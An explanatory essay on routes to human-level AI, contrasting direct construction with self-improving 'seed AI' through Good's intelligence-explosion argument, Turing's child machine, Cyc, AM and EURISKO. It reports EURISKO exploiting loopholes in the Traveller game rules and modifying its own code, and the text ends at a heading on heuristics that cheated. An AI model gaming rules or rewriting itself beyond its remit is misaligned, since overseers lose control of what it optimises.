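# Can a first-generation AI reach human level? Direct construction, self-improvement and the limits of weak early systems

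## What is being asked: two routes to human-level AI

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is a computer system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work an ordinary adult can do or learn to do. Researchers have proposed two broad ways to reach it. On the direct route, people design, program or train the system to that level without relying on it to improve itself. On the bootstrap route, people build a weaker system, which then does much of the work of improving itself to that level.

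The choice of route matters most for the first-generation system, meaning the first working version of a general AI design. On the direct route, people have to bring the design to adult human competence themselves, in that version or a later one. The bootstrap route only requires a first version good enough to improve itself, which sounds much easier if a system can do that below human level. The purest form of this idea is the seed AI, a term coined by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for an AI designed to understand, modify and repeatedly improve itself. According to a short definition on the web forum LessWrong, such a program would probably start with minimal intelligence and reach human level by rewriting its own source code many times.

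The direct route includes several methods. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) lists hand programming, machine learning, artificial evolution and the simulation of a brain neuron by neuron as ways to build a first AI. All of them count as direct as long as people run the process, which means they set up the learning algorithm, choose the data and decide when to stop. Training a neural network on a billion web pages is therefore direct construction rather than self-improvement.

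### What counts as human level

No single scale shows whether a machine is "human-level", because machines' abilities are uneven. A chess program can beat every living person at chess and do nothing else. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI) as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. By that standard, the AIs of October 2025 were narrower than such a person overall but far smarter on some specific tasks.

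People also disagree about which humans to compare the machine with. Chalmers uses the average human. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who do the same tasks as the machine with the same instructions and tools. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects the comparison altogether because people differ too much in schooling, culture and tools to supply a fixed reference point, and because human competence is itself uneven, fitted to the tasks people happen to face. That is a fair objection to using "human level" in a theorem, but a rough standard is enough for asking which route gets a machine to something like adult competence, provided the standard stays the same from case to case.

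The unevenness also matters to the bootstrap route, because a system only has to be good at improving AI, not at everything. A machine well below an adult overall might, in principle, be good enough at that task. Chalmers allows for this by distinguishing a capacity that can be used to improve itself, perhaps programming ability, from the capacities people care about, which may or may not improve along with it.

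### Four things that go by the name of self-improvement

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sorted 1,250 recent papers and concluded that "self-improvement" refers to at least four different things. Much confusion comes from offering evidence for one as evidence for another.

Learning new content is the most familiar kind of improvement. The system takes in facts or skills by a fixed method that people chose. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) remarked that nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and that a machine of the day could already store that many fairly easily. That storage did not make the machine clever, and Good thought the near-magical part of human memory was recall.

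A system can also change its own program. It might rewrite its code, its heuristics (rules of thumb that guide a search towards promising options), or its scaffold (the ordinary program around a language model that gives it tools, memory and instructions). In 2015 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed a three-level classification of such systems, which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes. The lowest level includes programs like polymorphic viruses, which alter their own code without necessarily working any better. Systems at the second level do improve, but within a fixed framework, where Yampolskiy expects diminishing returns.

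Improving the ability to improve is harder to achieve and to detect than improving at a task. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) use the word "improver" for whatever proposes, evaluates, selects and applies the changes. They point out that a system can produce steadily better agents without changing how it updates them. Suppose a coding agent rewrites its own tools and then fixes more bugs. To learn whether it has also become a better improver, someone would have to give the old and new versions the same improvement task and compare the results. Recursive self-improvement, in the strict sense, requires each gain to also raise the ability to make the next one. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*, from July 2026, finds no deployed system that has convincingly achieved this.

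Finally, an AI can help people build a successor. The AI doesn't have to rewrite itself, because the improvements go into the successor. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describing the stage the industry had reached as "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy."

### A loop with people in it

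This kind of help can still be recursive if the successor is better at helping. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe recursive improvement that runs through AI agents, people, automated tests and computing infrastructure, with no single program editing itself. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the "self" in "self-improvement" in a purely structural sense, meaning that the process feeds back into itself, whoever does the work.

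Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ widely in how much of the work the AI must do. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) includes cases where people still do almost everything, and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserves the term for an AI that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds "We are not there yet." By Ord's definition, Anthropic was already doing it. Claims that recursive self-improvement has or hasn't begun are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition is meant.

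A self-improvement loop without people in it is not necessarily a strong one. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Mikhail Burtsev (2026) treats self-improvement as a property of a whole research operation, and asks what fraction of a possible gain carries over from one system to the next. A laboratory full of people can pass on most of the gain if the staff check and adopt the AI's contributions efficiently, while a highly autonomous set-up can pass on very little if its outputs keep failing their tests.

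All this blurs the line between the two routes. By May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing most of the code that went into the company's codebase, while people still chose which problems to work on. That choice takes what the field calls research taste, skill at picking worthwhile questions and experiments. This could be the direct route, with people using AI as a tool, or the bootstrap route, with people supervising. One way to decide is to ask whether improvement would soon stop if the people left. If it would, this is still the direct route, because the improvement depends on them even if they write little of the code.

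### Good's argument and where it starts

Good gave the classic statement of the recursive idea. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever." Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

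The argument assumes that its first machine already exists. By definition, that machine is a better designer than any human, so the argument starts above human level and proceeds upward. It does not apply to a program that is worse at programming than its own programmers.

Good expected the first machine to arrive by the direct route. People would build it, most likely around vast artificial neural circuitry, and teach it much as they teach a child, with positive and negative reinforcement. They would find the right settings by successive approximation. Only later machines would be built by other machines. Until the first one arrived, he thought the best intellectual feats might come from people and computers working in very close partnership, which describes 2026 fairly well.

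Good came closest to discussing the range around human level in his reply to B. V. Bowden. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary ability would be uneconomical. But he thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build one, they could make it ultraintelligent at double the cost. His guess was about the effect of spending more money and did not involve self-improvement.

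In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that the process could start at a lower level, calling Good's starting condition sufficient but "far more than necessary". His main evidence is natural selection, which has no foresight and can't write a computer science paper, yet produced human beings. An AI might be cleverer than natural selection but less clever than a computer scientist, try far more changes than the scientist could, and use each gain to find the next. Natural selection never did the last of these; after producing *Homo erectus*, it did not use that species' intelligence to plan the next mutation.

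Yudkowsky also makes a good case against. Mice would struggle to do better than chance at modifying mice, and repeatedly running an optimizing compiler (a program that makes other programs faster) on itself does not produce runaway improvement. An AI may be able to do little to improve itself until it can do real computer science, and people would have to keep making the improvements until then. In 2013 he guessed that starting an intelligence explosion would take much more than a better compiler, but considerably less than many fast copies of John von Neumann, the mathematician he uses as an example of extreme ability.

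Natural selection gives only limited support to the idea that a weak early AI could reach human level. It shows that an unintelligent process can produce human intelligence, but by one estimate Yudkowsky cites, it went through between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms to do so, and no laboratory could repeat a search that large. Natural selection also did not improve itself in the way a self-improving AI would. Chalmers agrees that recursive self-improvement need not begin at the human level, but he adds that humans are still the clearest example of a system able to start it, and that it is not obvious anything less intelligent could.

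### Gain per round

Whether a weak system keeps improving or stalls depends largely on its gain per round. Each improvement makes another possible, and the gain per round is the size of the new improvement as a fraction of the previous one. If a system gains 10 points, which lets it find a further 5, then 2.5, and so on, the gain per round is one half, and the total approaches 20 but never passes it. In general, when the gain per round is constant and below one, the limit is the first improvement divided by one minus the gain per round, here 10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20. At nine tenths, the limit is 100. At one, there is no limit because every round adds another 10 points, and above one, each round adds more than the last.

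Chalmers gives an example in which a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. With these gains compounded, intelligence levels off a little over 21% above where it started. He offers this as one way the intelligence explosion might fail.

The bootstrap route can work without an explosion, however, if the gains add up to enough to cover the gap. Put human level at 100 points and let the first gain again be 10, with a gain per round of one half, so that each gain is half the previous one. A system that starts at 85 reaches 100 in two rounds. One that starts at 40 stalls just short of 60, and would need a gain per round above five sixths to reach 100. The route can therefore succeed with a low starting point or a weak loop, but not with both.

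A self-improvement loop that stalls can still be useful. If people add 10 points by hand, and the system builds on those as it did on its own gains, the total gain is nearly 20. This is still the direct route, with the system multiplying what people add, but from outside it may look much like self-improvement that sustains itself.

Yudkowsky illustrates the threshold with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, though he says he is not arguing by analogy. Here the corresponding figure is the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to. Enrico Fermi's team drew out a control rod in steps, and after every step but the last, the neutron level rose and then flattened. After the last step, this figure was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

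Burtsev's model of AI research has a similar threshold, at a gain of one per round. In this model, rapid progress on benchmarks is poor evidence about the gain, because it can come from more money, computers and staff while the feedback loop is too weak to sustain progress on its own. A loop that has just crossed the threshold can also look like ordinary acceleration for a while.

The arithmetic has its own weaknesses. No scale measures intelligence in points, and as Chalmers notes, an argument of this kind can succeed on one measure and fail on a rescaled one. The fraction may change from round to round, most obviously if the easy improvements are made first. The arithmetic also counts rounds of improvement rather than time. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time, and treats it separately from the economists' returns parameter, *r*, which describes how the speed of progress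 depends on the level already reached.

### Four questions to put to each case

The first question about any system is what it started with. A program that starts with a few hundred hand-written concepts is in a very different position from one that starts with a base model, a neural network that people have already trained on a large body of data. If most of a system's final ability was present at the start, self-improvement deserves only modest credit.

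The next question is what the system could change. It may have been able to revise its stored knowledge, heuristics, scaffold or network, but people often prevented it from changing anything else, including the procedure that made the changes.

Self-improvement requires an evaluator, something that determines whether the new version is better. It may be a test suite, the rules of a game, a proof checker or a person. Chen and colleagues include the evaluator in their definition of self-improvement, and report that nearly all the work they surveyed improves a system against a fixed outside standard, with people auditing the results. The evaluator can also hide a large human contribution, as when a program proposes a thousand changes and its programmer keeps the three good ones.

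We also need to know how far each system got before it stopped improving. For recent AI agents, a common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. For older programs, the record often shows only when they stopped producing interesting results. Why a project stopped matters as much as where, because one that ran out of money is weaker evidence about the bootstrap route than one that ran for thousands of rounds and found nothing further to improve.

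## Programming an adult mind or teaching a child machine: Turing and Cyc

The simplest version of the direct route is to write a whole mind as a program. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing estimated how long that would take. His test was the imitation game, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing doubted that a machine would need more than a billion bits of storage to play it well, about half his estimate for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He expected engineers to be able to build the hardware, so the remaining problem was programming.

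Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that at that rate sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket." With no days off, that comes to 1,000 × 60 × 365 × 50, or nearly 1.1 billion digits, which fits his storage estimate. The work would take 3,000 person-years, and Turing wanted a faster method.

Turing's goal was also well short of human level. He predicted that in about fifty years a machine would play the imitation game well enough that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. A program could do that and still be useless at most adult work.

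### The child machine

Turing observed that an adult mind comes from its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He proposed programming only the initial state and teaching the machine the rest. This would save work only if the initial state was simple, and he hoped it was. He suggested that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." As a first approximation, he assumed that teaching the machine would take as much work as teaching a human child.

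Turing did not expect the first child machine to be good. Experimenters would teach one, see how well it learned, then try another design. He compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection, but expected it to go faster because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it, while evolution depends on chance mutations.

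This is still a direct route because people run the whole process, even though the machine learns. The machine's most basic rules stay fixed as it learns, but Turing thought it might work out some of its own rules about which step of reasoning to try next, such as not using a method once a quicker one has been found. He also asked whether a machine could be "supercritical", like a nuclear pile large enough to sustain a chain reaction. He thought most human minds produce, on average, less than one new idea for each idea put into them, while a few produce more than one. This ratio is similar to the gain per round, but it counts ideas instead of improvements.

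Turing saw that reward and punishment could be only part of the teaching. If the teacher can communicate only through them, the pupil can't receive more binary digits of information than the number of rewards and punishments given. If education had to supply most of a billion binary digits, it would take almost 32 years without a break at one signal a second. Turing therefore wanted other, "unemotional" channels, through which the teacher could give the machine orders in a symbolic language.

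Turing also advised including a random element. He saw learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, which the machine can carry out in order or at random. He illustrated this with the problem of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. This example favours the orderly method because 81 is the only answer. Counting up from 51 finds it on the 31st try, while random guessing takes about 150 tries on average. He preferred random search for learning because many behaviours would satisfy a teacher, and an orderly search might begin in an enormous region containing none of them.

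Turing had already tried some of this on a small scale. Diane Proudfoot's *Child machines* describes his 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery", in which he hypothesised that an infant's cortex is an "unorganised machine" that training can turn into something like a general-purpose computer. One of his designs started with an incomplete program. A "pain" signal cancelled the machine's tentative instructions, and a "pleasure" signal made them permanent. He had no suitable computer, so he used "paper machines", which were people following rules with pencil and paper.

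The results disappointed Turing. The machine learned so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching. It was also hard to turn into a general-purpose computer without adding an organised memory, and with one it would no longer have been very unorganised. One small trial by hand is weak evidence, but it was an early hint that a nearly blank machine may be easy to build and very hard to teach. Proudfoot also quotes Turing's hope for "a sort of snowball effect", in which each thing the machine learned would make the next easier to learn, but Turing's own experiments never got that far.

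### How blank is the notebook?

Developmental psychologists can't ask babies what they expect, so they often measure how long babies look at things, assuming that surprising events hold their attention longer. In a well-known 1985 experiment, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until the babies lost interest. The experimenters then placed a box behind the screen. In one test, the screen stopped where it would have met the box. In the other, it swung through the full 180 degrees, as if the box had vanished.

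The babies looked longer at the full swing, even though they had already grown bored with it. The natural interpretation is that they expected the hidden box to still be there and to block the screen. Other researchers have since suggested that babies may prefer to watch the longer movement. Even if the first interpretation is right, the babies were five months old and could have learned how boxes behave from experience.

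Newborns provide a cleaner test because they have had very little time to learn. In 1991 Mark Johnson and colleagues reported that babies in roughly their first hour of life turned their eyes and heads further to follow a moving face-like pattern than one with the same features scrambled. Some of this preference is probably built in, but a tendency to look at faces is much simpler than an understanding of people.

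Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks babies start with much more than that. In a 2018 talk, reported in TechTarget's *Machine intelligence could benefit from child's play*, he said that Turing was brilliant "but he got this one wrong." He thinks newborns already see the world in terms of people, places and things, and that children learn by actively experimenting on it. He compares their built-in common sense to a game engine, the software that simulates objects and physics in a video game. In this comparison, babies learn by programming the engine to fit their own lives.

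The evidence for some head start is better than the evidence for a whole game engine at birth, and Tenenbaum himself says how babies come to build such engines is an open question. If he is right, Turing's plan still works but takes more effort, because programmers have to write the engine before any teaching can start. Tenenbaum also wants to build a child machine, one that "starts like a baby and learns like a child".

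Turing had allowed for this. He thought opinions might differ about how complex the child machine should be, and he considered one version with a complete system of logical inference built in, in which definitions and propositions would take up most of the storage.

In *A Separate Kind of Intelligence*, Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, notes that across a wide range of species, a longer childhood goes with greater adult intelligence and flexibility. She argues that childhood is a protected period of "high-temperature" search, in which children try out a wide and unruly range of ideas before they have to pursue particular goals. Her account gives Turing's random element a bigger role than he gave it. It also suggests a problem with his teaching method, since a teacher who rewards correct behaviour from the first day may narrow the search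 too soon.

Child machines built so far have been very limited. Anthony Oettinger's 1951 program, which Proudfoot describes, simulated a child sent out shopping. It learned which shops stocked which items, so that next time it could go straight to the right one. Decades later, the robot toddler Diego-san learned to reach for objects and bring them to its mouth. Neither came close to being able to learn through ordinary schooling.

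### Priming the pump by hand

The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat thought early learning programs stalled because they knew too little. "The more you know, the more (and faster) you can learn," he wrote in *When Will Machines Learn?* (1989). His own program EURISKO led him to this view. It was one of the largest of these programs, and even they contained only a tiny fraction of what a six-year-old knows. He saw two ways to supply the rest. One was essentially Turing's child machine with Tenenbaum's amendment, which meant working out everything that nature builds into a baby, building it into a machine with a suitable body, and raising the machine for years. The other, which he called priming the pump, was to write down what everybody knows and let the machine learn from there.

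Lenat and Mary Shepherd began the Cyc project in 1984. It combined the two routes to human-level AI. People would build the system by hand up to a threshold, and the system would then do most of the learning itself.

The threshold was the ability to read. The pen is an enclosure in "The box is in the pen" and a writing instrument in "The ink is in the pen", and a reader needs to know about boxes, ink and pens to tell which is meant. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum estimated that writers assume their readers already know between many hundreds of thousands and a few million such things. A program without this knowledge couldn't read well enough to learn it from books, so people would have to supply it first.

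The team started with encyclopedia articles, mostly to find out what the articles left unsaid. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) describes in detail how they encoded the first, a short entry on coke, the fuel made from coal. They began with the stated facts, for instance that coke is hard, grey and porous. Then they moved whatever they could to more general concepts, so that a fact about all chemical processes would only have to be entered once. Finally, they wrote down what the entry took for granted, for example that half a piece of coke is still a piece of coke, and that people run an industrial process because its products or effects are worth more to them than its inputs.

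In 1985, entering an average encyclopedia article into Cyc required dozens of new common-sense concepts. The team guessed that after a few thousand articles the number would level off at about one new concept for every ten articles. They estimated that entering a one-volume encyclopedia would take about 150 person-years, at a paragraph per person per day. If they fell behind, one option was to connect Cyc to a language program so that it could read some of the remaining articles itself.

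Common sense was awkward to write down. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives the example that people can usually see each other's noses but not each other's hearts, except during heart surgery. The Cyc team therefore treated most assertions as true by default and attached each one to the contexts in which it held. They also looked for general rules that could replace many specific ones. Stating that a moose is not a mouse, and so on for every pair among 10,000 kinds of living things, would have taken about a hundred million rules. The team instead used the biologists' classification and a single rule that two groups do not overlap unless one is a subgroup of the other.

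### How far Cyc got

In 1989 Lenat reported that Cyc had half a million entries and that each new fact was taking less and less work to add. He expected a hundred times as many entries by the end of 1994. He thought that at roughly that point it would become more efficient for Cyc to learn mostly on its own and from online texts, and he jokingly gave the date as September 1, 1994.

By 1995 people had spent a hundred person-years on Cyc and written about a million axioms by hand. Lenat had originally set a million as the critical mass for learning, but he still described the project as moving towards that transition. In WIRED's 1994 interview *CYC-O*, the interviewer pointed out that the estimate of how many rules Cyc needed had risen from one million to two million and then to four million. Lenat replied that the team had "drastically underestimated how ambiguous humans are", and that 20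 to 40 million more things had to go in over the next decade.

Work on Cyc continued for decades. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes the essayist Yuxi Liu, who puts the total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. The early spending is uncertain. Cycorp, the company Lenat founded to continue the work, gives $100 million for the first decade, while press reports in 2001 put the whole cost until then at about $50 million. By Liu's count, the labour was two-thirds of what Turing estimated for programming an adult mind by hand.

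These figures also allow a rough check of whether Cyc's existing knowledge made new knowledge much easier to add. If it had, output per person should have risen far more over nearly thirty years than it did, from about 10,000 assertions per person-year in the 1995 numbers to about 15,000 in Liu's. The comparison is crude, because Lenat considered the number of assertions a misleading measure when one good rule can replace a million, but people were still doing the work of adding knowledge.

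The same was true of Cyc's reasoning. At first the team looked for one fast, general method of drawing conclusions, an approach that *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) calls a trap. The team kept a general theorem prover as a last resort, but it timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and they switched it off about a decade before the paper. They relied instead on specialised reasoners, each fast at one type of problem, which grew in number from 20 in 1989 to more than 1,100. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the team asked human experts how they did it quickly, and often wrote another reasoner based on the answer. Cyc helped its builders by suggesting generalisations and pointing out contradictions, but people supplied the better methods and checked every axiom before it was added.

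Cyc never learned to read well enough to take over from the people writing its axioms. In 2023, nearly thirty years after Cyc was due to start reading, its creator, Lenat, conceded in a paper with Marcus that its understanding of language was often not good enough, and certainly not as good as ChatGPT's. One of their proposals was to have a language model, which learns from human text without hand-written axioms, translate English into Cyc's logical language, with Cyc correcting the results. When they tried this with GPT-3 on a question about touching a blue object in Paris, the translation treated the date as the thing that did the touching. Even so, they thought this might be an easier starting point than having Cyc translate the English itself.

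*One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) reports that Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, called Cyc "the most notorious failure in the history of AI". Cyc did fail to become a machine that educates itself, and lack of time was not the reason. It's less clear whether 30 million assertions were too few or whether more would never have helped. Language models suggest the second explanation, because they learned to read without anyone first writing common sense down for them.

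Cyc was useful for other things. Its users included the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*. Lenat and Marcus describe a project with the Cleveland Clinic in which researchers had found many unreliable statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases. Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain each link. These chains often predicted something else, such as a slightly raised vitamin D level, that could be checked in the patients' records.

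Cyc's defenders most valued this traceable reasoning. The system could show every step of an argument and where each fact came from, which Lenat and Marcus thought the chatbots of mid-2023 could not do reliably. Cyc's performance may not fully explain its limited influence. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that outsiders were lukewarm partly because the system was closed to them. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus does not expect anyone to simply swap Cyc in for language models, but he maintains that getting machines to represent and reason about common sense "still must be done."

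## AM and EURISKO: programs that searched for their own rules

Before Lenat began writing common sense down by hand, he spent most of a decade on programs meant to make discoveries themselves. He built the first, AM (Automated Mathematician), for his 1976 doctoral thesis at Stanford. AM used heuristics Lenat had written to search for interesting concepts in elementary mathematics. Its successor, EURISKO, could also search for better heuristics, which makes it one of the first real attempts at the bootstrap route. Yudkowsky later used it as a precedent for seed AI.

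### How AM worked

AM stored each concept as a frame, a record with named slots. One slot held the concept's definition, and others held examples, links to more general concepts, and a score for the concept's worth. The journalist George Johnson reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984) that AM started with 115 concepts from set theory, the mathematics of collections of objects. They included equality and union, but not numbers.

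A definition was a short program, written in the programming language Lisp, that returned true if the concept applied to a given object and false if it didn't. For instance, the definition of "set of sets" checked that the object was a set and that each of its members was a set. AM made new concepts by editing and combining these programs. Changing "set" to "list" throughout this definition produced a test for lists of lists. AM could not check beforehand whether an edited program would be meaningful. As Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983), it treated the new program as the definition of some related concept, gave that concept a frame, and might later look for examples of it.

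The heuristics narrowed down which changes to try. One was to take any interesting operation f(x, y) on two things of the same kind and study g(x) = f(x, x), which uses the same thing twice. This turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring. Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons point out in *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (1982) that the heuristic also works outside mathematics, where it turns "employed by" into "self-employed".

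AM kept an agenda of possible tasks, such as finding examples of a new concept. Each task came with reasons for doing it, which determined its priority. AM took the highest-priority task and ran the relevant heuristics, which could fill in slots, define new concepts or add tasks to the agenda.

### From lists to prime numbers

Ken Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1987) describes how AM got from lists to numbers. Haase had rebuilt parts of AM and EURISKO at MIT while working on his own discovery program, CYRANO.

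AM had a Lisp test for whether two lists were equal, which it loosened into a test for whether they were the same length. A heuristic called CANONIZE then looked for a standard form for lists, such that two lists are the same length exactly when their standard forms are equal. It got one by replacing every element with the symbol T. The lists (cat, dog, fish) and (7, 7, 2) both become (T, T, T), which is one way to write the number three. Lenat named this concept "Numbers".

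AM then applied its old operations to the new objects. Combining (T, T) with (T, T, T) gives five Ts, so combining these collections amounted to addition. Addition led to multiplication, and multiplication led to divisors through a heuristic for studying the inverse of any interesting operation.

Accounts differ on how AM reached the primes. In Johnson's version, a heuristic for looking at extreme cases led it to numbers with only two divisors, the primes. In Haase's, AM found that some but not most factorisations were pairs, made a concept of those factorisations, and looked at which numbers had them. AM then restricted addition to primes and found that the results matched the even numbers. This gave it a version of Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

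AM got a long way by editing list-testing programs, but its starting concepts helped a great deal. They included the bag, a collection that ignores order but allows repeats. Lenat himself thought AM's discovery of arithmetic meant little, because a bag is the natural way to represent numbers that are about to be added or multiplied.

### Where AM ran dry

In one hour-long run, AM defined about 200 new concepts, roughly half of them reasonable. According to Johnson, the share of good concepts later fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, and AM began defining things like numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat thought AM got worse because his heuristics were about sets, while AM had moved into number theory and needed new heuristics, which it could not write. When he added some himself, the success rate rose only slightly. This was an early sign that missing heuristics were not the whole problem.

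### Making heuristics improvable

Lenat's solution was to treat a heuristic as another concept. In EURISKO, which he conceived in 1976, each heuristic had its own frame, with slots for its conditions, actions, running time and past results, and a "Worth" score from 0 to 1,000. Any heuristic could then be applied to any other, or to itself. One heuristic was to make narrower versions of anything that was sometimes useful but sometimes only took up a lot of time. It fitted its own description, so EURISKO applied it to itself and got several narrower versions, at least one of them useful.

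Most early attempts went badly. Lenat eventually found the reason by working out why AM had done so well. Many basic mathematical concepts take only a line or two of Lisp, so a small change to one often produces another. Heuristics lack this close relationship with Lisp. Each had an IF part and a THEN part, many over a page long, and almost any small change made the heuristic useless or worse. This also helps explain AM's decline. As AM built new concepts on earlier ones, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and its edits stopped working.

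Lenat fixed this by breaking the heuristics into smaller pieces. Many of them ended by printing something, for instance, so he created a slot just for final printing and took the print commands out of the THEN parts. Over six years, he and his colleagues did the same for other kinds of tests and actions, until the average piece of code in a slot had shrunk from 60 lines to 3. Small changes then began to produce good heuristics. EURISKO eventually created new kinds of slot itself, about one for every seven heuristics it found. But it had been stuck until people worked out what was wrong and changed how it stored heuristics.

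After that, EURISKO did learn a little about how to improve heuristics. It once tried to generalize a heuristic that had often succeeded by changing an AND in its conditions to an OR. The new version passed its first relevance check much more often, but was actually relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. It tested these for a while and kept two, including one against replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions.

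Lenat and colleagues noticed that most of EURISKO's successful new heuristics differed from old ones in their conditions, and very few differed in their actions. So EURISKO mostly learned when to use the methods it already had, and seldom found new ones.

### Eight fields

Lenat applied EURISKO to eight fields, with very uneven results: mathematics, Lisp programming, simulated evolution, games in general, war-game fleets, three-dimensional computer chips, heuristics, and the design of new slots.

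In mathematics, EURISKO considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours, and 200 of them proved interesting. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics, but none was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. EURISKO never played Go very well. In the evolution simulation, animals barely improved when mutations were random, but improved quickly when heuristics linked related changes, so that an animal might get thicker fur, more fat and smaller ears in one generation.

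The Lisp work let EURISKO modify parts of its own program. It found that one of Lisp's equality tests was a faster, stricter version of another, and substituted the faster test in its own code. Most of these substitutions introduced bugs, but a few changes of this kind improved the program.

EURISKO did best at designing fleets and chips. Lenat thought this was because both fields were complex, possible to simulate and little explored by people, so good ideas were still easy to find.

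### The Traveller contests

In the Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron contest, players designed fleets of futuristic warships on an imaginary budget of a trillion credits. Each ship had about 50 settings, and a fleet could have up to 100 ships. Lenat added 146 concepts to EURISKO by hand to describe the game, and gave it what looked like a good starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO then altered its fleets and simulated battles between them. The changes were random at first, but EURISKO gradually turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. One of the most useful rules was to choose nearly extreme values.

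At the 1981 national championship in San Mateo, California, EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Its opponents typically had about 20 ships with thin armour and one huge gun each. In the usual battle, the first exchange of fire left EURISKO with 81 ships and its opponent with 15. After four exchanges, EURISKO had 46 ships and its opponent had one. EURISKO won the tournament, though nobody connected with the program had played the game before.

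The organisers changed the rules, and in 1982 EURISKO won again with a very different fleet, mostly fast ships with no armour. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers then threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time, so he stopped entering.

The 1982 victories are the best evidence that EURISKO had become a better designer rather than just finding one good design. Many of the fleet-building heuristics it had learned still worked after the game's rules changed. At a regional contest that February, the organisers announced a dozen rule changes a couple of days beforehand, and EURISKO still produced a winning fleet. But Lenat also knew the game better by then, and he reported no run under the new rules without the old heuristics, which would have shown how much they helped.

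Lenat also did much of the judging. He let EURISKO run overnight, and each morning he removed heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He put the credit for the win at "about 60/40% Lenat/EURISKO" and thought neither could have won alone. The program came up with all the innovative designs, but did not always recognise a good one. One morning Lenat found that a fleet had lost everything except a small lifeboat, which nothing could hit. Lenat and colleagues write that EURISKO had not fully recognised the value of this, so they included a similar craft in the tournament fleet. In the 1981 final, Lenat pointed out that with this ship he could prolong the battle indefinitely, and his opponent surrendered.

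Many of EURISKO's discoveries were loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat did not claim that these discoveries would help a real navy.

### Three-dimensional chips

The chip project offers a rough measure of how much heuristics helped. James Gibbons, an engineer at Stanford, was developing chips with circuits stacked in layers, and the team had EURISKO design devices for them out of small blocks of different materials. When EURISKO combined blocks at random, it produced a device every 0.9 seconds, and about one in 10,000 was valuable. Guided by about a hundred heuristics, it took 30 seconds per device, but about one in ten was valuable. The heuristics therefore cut the average time to find a valuable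 device from about 9,000 seconds to 300, a thirtyfold improvement.

The figures are shaky, however. Lenat and colleagues also put the random success rate at less than one in a billion, but their runs could not have established this, because thousands of hours at 4,000 devices an hour would produce tens of millions of devices at most. Six of the first twelve devices from the guided search were exceptionally valuable, but all six came from a single heuristic for making designs more symmetrical, and Gibbons had already invented one of them independently. Another computed two logical functions at once, and Gibbons built a working version in April 1982.

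### Heuristics that cheated

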